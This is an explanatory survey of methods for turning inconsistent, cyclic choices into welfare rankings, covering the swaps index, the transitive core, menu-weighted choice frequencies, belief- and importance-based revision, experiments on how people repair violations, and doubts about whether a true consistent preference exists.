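Counting contradicted choices treats a person who picks her second-best option like one who picks her worst. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, count how far down the ranking each choice falls. If she chooses a from a menu and the ranking places three of the available options above a, the choice costs three swaps. The swaps index of a record is

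min Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that the ranking places above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of her choices in which she faced menu A and took a, and the minimum is over all rankings. The procedure returns the rankings that reach this minimum.

For the record 3, 1, 1, 2 (her choices from {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}), three rankings tie at two swaps. The ranking 1, 2, 3 needs both swaps for the choice of 3 from the full menu. The ranking 1, 3, 2 needs one for that choice and one for the choice of 2 from {2, 3}, while 3, 1, 2 needs one each for the choices from {1, 3} and {2, 3}. These are the same three rankings that Bernheim and Rangel's relation allows. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost never occur when frequencies can take any value, but ties are easy to find when someone faces each menu exactly once, because the frequencies are then equal.

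With three options and one choice per menu, the sequential solution is always among the rankings with the fewest swaps, but with four options it may not be. For example, if someone follows the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 except for choosing 4 from the full menu, the sequential solution requires six swaps, while the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 requires three.

The swaps can also be counted pair by pair. If a ranking places x above y, each time the person chose y with x available adds one swap. If the record contains only choices between two options, with each pair appearing once, the total is the number of preferences the ranking reverses. The procedure then returns the same rankings as the smallest edit, and finding them is just as hard.

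Apesteguia and Ballester show that seven criteria determine the index, up to a change of scale:

- continuity: a small change in the frequencies changes the index only slightly;
- rationality: the index is zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice;
- concavity: pooling two records never gives less inconsistency than their weighted average;
- piecewise linearity: the possible records divide into one group for each ranking, and within a group the index of a mixture is the weighted average;
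- ordinal consistency: the cost of a rare stray choice depends only on how the ranking orders the options on that menu;
- disjoint composition: a rare stray choice of a costs as much as two stray choices of a from smaller menus that divide the other options between them;
- neutrality.

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed measuring the share of choices one must drop to make the rest consistent. This measure meets all of these criteria except disjoint composition, so anyone who prefers counting swaps to counting contradicted choices has to defend that criterion. Accepting it means treating passing over two better options as twice as bad as passing over one. That is a rough guess when nobody knows how much better the options are, and Apesteguia and Ballester offer versions of the swap count with other weights for cases where the analyst knows more.

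Their main argument for the index is that it can recover a true ranking from choices that contain mistakes. If, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both, then her true ranking has the fewest swaps. Any other ranking places at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the swap count only for menus that contain both and from which she chose one of them. Since she chose the better one more often, the exchange reduces the number of swaps. Repeating this leads to the true ranking.

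Counting contradicted choices can pick the wrong ranking here. Suppose someone's true ranking is x, y, z. She chooses between y and z 11 times, taking y 5 times and z 6 times. She chooses from all three 20 times, taking x 10 times, y 7 times and z 3 times. Over both menus she takes y 12 times and z 9 times. The ranking x, y, z has the fewest swaps, 19 against 22 for x, z, y. But x, z, y contradicts only 15 choices, against 16 for x, y, z. Both rankings put x first, so each contradicts all 10 choices of y or z from the full menu, whichever of the two she took.

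The condition holds for several standard models of error, such as those in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option. It can fail if she overlooks options, because she may rarely choose a good option that she seldom notices. Lu and Netzer extend the recovery result to consumers who choose among infinitely many baskets of goods, and also find models that violate the condition.

The swaps index can reverse a comparison that no choice contradicts. Suppose a person makes 100 choices: x from {x, y} 49 times, y from {y, z} 49 times, z from {x, z} once and y from {x, y, z} once. The index picks the ranking x, y, z, which requires only two swaps. But the person never chose x when z was available, so z is better than x by Bernheim and Rangel's relation. That comparison depends on two choices, while the swaps index also uses the 98 choices that link x to z through y. Which answer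 is better depends on whether indirect evidence may outweigh direct evidence when there is much more of it.

### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, accepts gaps in the answer instead of overruling choices on thin evidence. His rule uses only comparisons between two options. Writing x ≽ y for "at least as good as", it keeps x ≽ y if, for every option z,

- z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and
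- y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

In other words, x must do at least as well as y against every third option. If all the preferences are strict, the rule keeps exactly those that belong to no cycle of three.

For a single cycle of three options, the transitive core keeps none of the preferences. This also satisfies neutrality, because leaving all three pairs open treats the options alike. The diner's two cycles of three contain every preference she stated except b→c. The transitive core therefore keeps only b→c and leaves her other five comparisons open, although reversing one preference would have been enough to make them all consistent.

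The rule does better when a single preference conflicts with a long ranking. Suppose someone ranks ten options consistently, except that she prefers the last to the first. The core drops the 17 comparisons that involve the first or last option and keeps the other 28, even though each of those 28 lies on a longer cycle.

Six criteria lead to the transitive core and to no other rule:

- prudence: the rule keeps x ≽ y only if the person stated it;
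- it keeps every preference that lies on no cycle;
- neutrality;
- reversing all the preferences reverses the answer;
- if it keeps a preference in a large set of comparisons, it also keeps it in any smaller set that contains the two options;
- if it keeps a preference when any single third option is present, it keeps it when all of them are.

The last criterion is the main reason that cycles of three decide the outcome. Slater had objected that no reason had been given for using such cycles as the unit of inconsistency. Nishimura gives one, but anyone who thinks the diner's cycle of four is evidence against b→c will reject this criterion, because it ignores that cycle.

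The core works best on preferences like those of the coffee drinker with 1,000 cups. Say she prefers less sugar but can taste a difference only when it exceeds 100 grains. Cups 200 and 201 taste the same to her. She prefers cup 200 to cup 301, which has 101 more grains, but cup 201 tastes the same to her as cup 301, which has only 100 more. Because cup 200 does better against cup 301 than cup 201 does, the core ranks cup 200 higher. The same reasoning puts all 1,000 cups in strict order. Nishimura proves a general version of this result, which requires that the options differ in value by more than twice the smallest noticeable difference.

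Nishimura reports that no rule meets all six criteria when stated preferences may be incomplete, so a person with gaps in her preferences can't rely on the rule. For preferences over gambles, *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) defines a related core, the largest transitive part of the preferences that also satisfies the independence axiom and fits coherently with the rest.

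### Weighing the menus

Chambers and Hayashi (2012), in *Choice and individual welfare*, start from the view that any method of inferring welfare from choices is subjective and depends on the economist who applies it. They work with frequencies, and their main criterion concerns mixtures. If a procedure ranks x above y for two sets of choice frequencies, Chambers and Hayashi require it to do so for any mixture of the two. Together with some technical conditions, this forces the procedure to score each option by

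u(x) = Σ w(A) × (the share of choices from A in which she takes x), summed over all menus A,

and to rank the options by score, with ties where scores are equal. The weight w(A) measures how much a choice from menu A counts. As Chambers and Hayashi say, the procedure needs a "prior view" of these weights, and the choices themselves can't supply it.

Badly chosen weights can even violate identity. Suppose someone's choices all follow the ranking 1, 2, 3, the menu {2, 3} has weight 10, and the other three menus have weight 1. Option 2 then scores 10 and option 1 scores 3. This can't happen if the weights are positive and depend only on the size of the menu, because a higher-ranked option is chosen from at least as many menus of each size as a lower-ranked one, and from more menus of size two. Neutrality is another reason to make the weights depend only on menu size.

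We can score each option by adding the weights of the menus it was chosen from, with a weight of 1 for each pair and w for the full menu of three. For the record 3, 1, 1, 2, option 1 scores 2, option 2 scores 1 and option 3 scores w. The ranking is 1, 2, 3 if w is below 1; 1, 3, 2 if w is between 1 and 2; and 3, 1, 2 if w is above 2. If we settle ties by the choice between the tied options, any w above 2 reproduces the sequential solution for all 24 records, and w = 1 gives the rule that ranks options by how often the person chose them. With three options, the two procedures therefore differ in how much weight they give a choice from the full menu relative to choices between pairs.

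The procedures answer as follows for this record:

| Procedure | Answer for the record 3, 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| Sequential solution | 3, 1, 2 |
| Fewest contradicted choices | 1, 2, 3 |
| Fewest swaps | 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 2 |
| Bernheim and Rangel's relation | 1 above 2, the rest open |
| Transitive core of the choices between pairs | 1, 2, 3 |
| Choice frequencies with equal weights | 1 first, 2 and 3 level |

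### How much real choices leave open

Gaps matter little in practice if real choices produce few of them. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how many gaps Bernheim and Rangel's relation and the transitive core leave in two datasets. In the first, 102 students chose among plans for paying them €48 in instalments. Each student made 22 choices, one from every menu within each of two sets of four plans. The second dataset covers ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The figures below cover only the 53 per cent of students whose choices contained cycles and all of the shoppers, since every shopper's choices did.

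| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared by Bernheim and Rangel's relation | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs compared by the transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left per menu, Bernheim and Rangel | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

An option is left if the relation ranks nothing else on the menu above it, so a value of 1 would mean that the relation always singles out one option. If someone chose at random from every menu of four plans, Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank only a third of the pairs on average. The students' inconsistent choices were therefore far more orderly than random ones. In an earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the relation gave no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice but tight predictions for most of the observed ones.

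The shoppers' records don't cover every menu, so the proof that Bernheim and Rangel's relation has no cycles doesn't apply to them. The relation had cycles for 19 per cent of the shoppers. The transitive core had none, but it compared slightly fewer pairs.

There is less evidence about the procedures that return complete rankings. Apesteguia and Ballester applied their index to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy made fully consistent choices. For the other 58, the swaps index and the number of contradicted choices gave nearly the same ordering by inconsistency, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The two measures still ordered some people differently. One participant had only two choices that contradicted the best ranking, but they required five swaps, while another had three contradicted choices that required one swap each.

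These figures show how precise the answers are and how closely two measures of inconsistency agree. They can't show which answer is right, because both relations Bouacida and Martin tested fit the observed choices by construction, and neither data set records what participants would have said about their own inconsistencies.

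## Should the person's own reasons decide which preference gives way?

People often know why they prefer one thing to another. Suppose the diner has eaten b, c and d but not a, and stated a→b and a→c because a friend praised a. She prefers d to a because a contains peanuts, which make her ill. The smallest edit reverses d→a and puts the meal with peanuts first. The ranking b, c, d, a instead reverses the two preferences based on the friend's praise and keeps d→a, which she has a good reason for.

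Weights on the arrows can express part of this by making a→b and a→c easier to reverse. But separate weights for each arrow don't show that one reason can support several preferences. If the diner learns that her friend was describing a different dish, a→b and a→c lose their support together, and she gives up only one belief by dropping both.

Another diner might state the same six preferences but have tasted everything and prefer d to a only because of an advertisement. Her reasons support the ranking a, b, c, d, but a procedure that receives only the graph must give both diners the same answer. To follow their reasons, it needs further input, such as beliefs about which options are better or a judgement about which comparisons matter more.

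### Following beliefs about what is better

For many choices, it may not matter how someone restores consistency, as long as she ends up with a ranking. Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, argues that the method matters if she believes some options are better than others regardless of what she currently prefers. His main case is a person whose moral judgements form a cycle. He also mentions people who are unsure of their own preferences and people who choose on someone else's behalf.

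In his model an act yields an outcome in each possible state of the world, and the person assigns probabilities both to the states and to claims that one act is better than another. Her final preferences must form a ranking and obey Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that she maximises expected utility. Two conditions then tie her preferences to her beliefs:

- likelihood of betterness: she prefers one act to another exactly when she thinks it more likely to be the better of the two, and is indifferent exactly when she thinks each equally likely to be better;
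- expectation of betterness: her beliefs about which of two acts with uncertain outcomes is better must fit her beliefs about which outcomes are better.

A small calculation shows how such conditions can clash with expected utility. One natural way to spell out the expectation condition is to take an average over the states. Suppose a person is 60 per cent sure that x is better than y, 60 per cent sure that y is better than z, and 60 per cent sure that x is better than z. She considers two acts, and three states are equally likely:

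| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | x | y | z |
| Act g | y | z | x |

The probability that f is better is the average of 60, 60 and 40 per cent, or about 53 per cent, so the likelihood condition requires her to prefer f. But each act gives her a one-third chance of each of x, y and z, so expected utility requires her to be indifferent. She can satisfy both requirements only if she is 70 per cent sure that x is better than z.

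In general, the amounts by which her confidence exceeds 50 per cent must add up along the ranking. Their total can't exceed 50 percentage points, because nobody can be more than 100 per cent sure. If a ranking of 101 options has equal steps, she can be at most 50.5 per cent sure that each option is better than the next.

Nissan-Rozen derives a much stronger result from his own two conditions in his working paper *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010). He shows that if there are infinitely many alternatives, the agent must end up indifferent between all of them except two. Someone who consulted her beliefs to repair a cycle would therefore lose nearly all her preferences.

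The likelihood condition is easier to reject than the expectation condition. Nissan-Rozen regards the expectation condition as a principle of rationality, but he says the likelihood condition is neither a principle of rationality nor a moral rule. He bases the likelihood condition on the idea that a moral theory must be able to motivate people, which it can't do if it requires them to act against what they think is probably right. He concedes that following the condition is sometimes unjustified.

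One problem is that judgements can each be probable even when they cannot all be true. Suppose someone thinks the true order of three options, from best to worst, is xyz, yzx or zxy, and finds these equally likely. She then gives a probability of two thirds to x ranking above y, to y ranking above z, and to z ranking above x. If she follows the likelier judgement about each pair, her preferences form a cycle, even though every order she takes seriously is consistent. The Condorcet cycle in voting has the same structure, with voters' ballots in place of her hypotheses.

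The likelihood condition also does not account for how much is at stake. If x has a 51 per cent chance of being slightly better than y and a 49 per cent chance of being far worse, the condition still requires the person to prefer x. Someone who can say how much better or worse x might be could weight each probability by that amount. Nissan-Rozen rules this out for the moral cases he has in mind, arguing that an account of them should not refer to degrees of moral value.

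### Preferences over the comparisons

A person who can't put probabilities on her judgements may still know which of two comparisons she would rather keep. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner base a revision method on this idea, which they take from the economist Amartya Sen.

In one example, a streaming service believes that a user prefers an art-house film, a, to a biopic, b, and the biopic to a comedy, c. The user then reports that she prefers c to a, and the service has to accept this. The rankings c, a, b and b, c, a each reverse two pairs of the old ranking, while c, b, a reverses all three, so counting reversals leaves the first two tied. If the user cares more about her preference for a over b than about her preference for b over c, the service should choose c, a, b, which keeps the first.

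For longer rankings, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the new preferences and every old preference that doesn't lie on a cycle with them.
2. Go through the pairs of neighbours in the old ranking, from the most important comparison to the least.
3. Add each comparison, together with whatever follows from it, unless this would create a cycle.

Suppose the old ranking is a, b, c, d and the new preference is c→a. The preferences for a, b and c over d are not part of any cycle, so they stay. If a→b is more important than b→c, the method adds a→b and skips b→c, which gives c, a, b, d. If b→c is more important, the result is b, c, a, d.

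Haret and Wallner propose four postulates for procedures that revise one ranking into another:

- the new ranking follows from the new preferences together with some of the old ones;
- if the new preferences contradict each other, the old ranking stays;
- the result depends on the content of the preferences and not on their wording;
- if the revised ranking already agrees with some further preferences, adding those to the new ones makes no difference.

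The postulate about what the ranking follows from rules out the order c, b, a in the film example, because neither the old ranking nor the user's report supports c→b or b→a.

With three options, a procedure satisfies the postulates if and only if it uses this method with some order of importance over the neighbouring comparisons, as their main theorem claims. With four options the theorem is false, because some procedures satisfy the postulates without using the method, and others use the method without satisfying the postulates.

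Take the old ranking a, b, c, d and the new preference d→a, as when Alice learned that bananas are healthier than apples. The method keeps d→a and the two most important of a→b, b→c and c→d. It can therefore return b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; or d, a, b, c. Another procedure picks, from the rankings that respect the new preferences, the one that reverses the fewest pairs of the old ranking, and settles ties by a fixed list. This procedure satisfies all four postulates, yet it can return b, d, a, c, which no order of importance produces. (The proof assumes that a revision that has to keep b→c and d→a will also keep exactly one of a→b and c→d. The ranking b, d, a, c keeps neither.)

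The method can also fail to produce a complete ranking. Suppose the new preferences are c→a and d→b, and a→b is the most important of the old comparisons. The method then puts c first and b last, but leaves a and d unordered.

So the postulates don't require a procedure to respect what matters to the person, since one that only counts reversals can satisfy them too. The method is still a reasonable way to use an order of importance if she has one and adds a rule for any pairs it leaves open. But it considers only the importance of neighbouring comparisons. If the diner cares least about b→c, the method returns c, d, a, b, which also reverses a→c and b→d, however strongly she feels about those.

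### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Savage once changed his own choices between gambles to fit his axioms, and wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people see their inconsistencies in this way. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages:

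1. Participants considered general rules, such as transitivity, and decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves.
2. They chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which the researchers had picked because such choices often violate the rules.
3. They saw each rule they had accepted next to any choices of theirs that violated it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

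Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to find out whether people would accept whatever rule they were offered. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A.

Eighty-three per cent of participants accepted transitivity and 11 per cent accepted its opposite. But 43 per cent of those who accepted transitivity then violated it. Across all six rules, people who had accepted a rule violated it about as often as people who hadn't. The table shows what participants did about their violations. It also includes a later online study of 500 people, which tested only the independence axiom for lotteries and its opposite.

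| Rule accepted and violated | Violations | Left as they were | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

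People usually changed their choices to fit transitivity, but never to fit its opposite. Although there were few cases, this suggests that most participants who accepted transitivity saw violating it as a mistake and wanted to correct it.

This doesn't show how people would want to repair the inconsistency. Changing any one choice in a cycle of three makes the choices consistent, and Nielsen and Rehbeck selected their lotteries to provoke violations, not to study which choices people revise. They mention work by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, who compare risky investment decisions before and after people have a chance to reconcile them. One participant's comment in the Nielsen and Rehbeck study fits the idea that weakly held preferences should give way first. The participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all.

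The online results are a reason for caution. Participants changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence exactly as often as they did to fit independence. Some may have deferred to whichever rule was on the screen. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up the axiom (36 against 17 per cent), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck also find some evidence of fatigue. In a version of the laboratory experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of violations unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

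In 1974, however, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found that people went on violating axioms even after seeing arguments for them. The result may depend on how researchers present the conflict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that both of the main experimental approaches to the question involve some "education" or "preaching".

### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

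Some procedures are meant to recover the preference behind a person's mistakes. Nishimura, for example, presents the transitive core as a way to infer someone's true preferences from choices that mistakes have made intransitive. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that attempts to recover such preferences assume a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor philosophy gives good grounds to believe in one.

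In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while people who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Correct reasoning may require the two values to agree without determining what they should be, just as it may require the diner to break her cycle without determining where.

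The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, replied that nobody has to believe in an inner agent to correct for particular errors. If the diner prefers a only because she misread the menu, we can discount that preference without claiming that a hidden self has already ranked all four meals. This is a good defence of removing identifiable errors, but it is less help when a procedure has to choose between preferences that don't rest on errors.

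Infante and colleagues' objection is also weaker if a person adopts the ranking as a decision about how to act from now on. She then has no hidden ranking to get wrong, but she also can't defend the result by saying it was her true preference all along.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that some cycles need no repair. In his example, Fred is choosing lunch. He prefers $4 spaghetti to a $2 slice of pizza, and $6 saltimbocca to the spaghetti, because in each case the food is clearly better and the extra $2 hardly matters to him. But the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, and that difference does matter to him, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

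Baumann gives each comparison a score for taste and a score for money. For Fred, each step up adds 0.3 for taste and subtracts 0.001 for the extra $2, a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza subtracts 0.6 for taste and adds 0.799 for the $4 saved, a net gain of 0.199. The cycle arises because the money scores, unlike the taste scores, are not additive.

On this basis, Baumann holds that a cycle may be rational if the preferences depend on two or more criteria and at least one of them fails to add up in this way. He thinks a cycle is irrational if only one criterion matters, such as the taste of fruit, or if all the criteria add up. He accepts that Fred has no best option, but argues that Fred can't be at fault for this because he can't do better in this situation.

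If Baumann is right, asking Fred for his reasons won't reveal which preference should give way, because he has a good reason for each. One reply is that the reasons look worse when considered together. Two steps of $2 make $4, so if $4 matters a great deal to Fred, he was wrong to disregard both steps. Baumann can answer that choice is essentially comparative, so $4 need not matter only as much as its parts combined. But Fred still has to choose something to eat, and he remains open to a money pump.

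A more general difficulty is that someone's behavior alone can't show which of her preferences are errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which is about whether AI systems could learn what people want by observing them.

A person's behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into choices. For any ranking of the four meals, including d, c, b, a, some decision rule would produce the diner's six statements, even if it is just the rule "make these six statements, whatever you want". Her statements alone therefore exclude none of the 24 possible rankings.

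Armstrong and Mindermann show that dismissing such rules as contrived and looking for the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. One is that the person makes no mistakes and wants to do exactly what she does. Another is that she always does the worst thing by her own standards, and so wants the opposite.

We can still learn about preferences despite their result if we add an assumption about error. Apesteguia and Ballester assume that a person chooses the better of two options more often than the worse one, so we can infer her ranking from the record. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's choices are closer to what they want when they can see the rule and their violation of it together. Neither assumption follows from the choices alone, so each needs other support, such as knowledge of how attention fails or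 the diner's account of her reasons. If we trust her when she says she has never tasted a, we have grounds to doubt a→b and a→c that we could not get from her six arrows alone.
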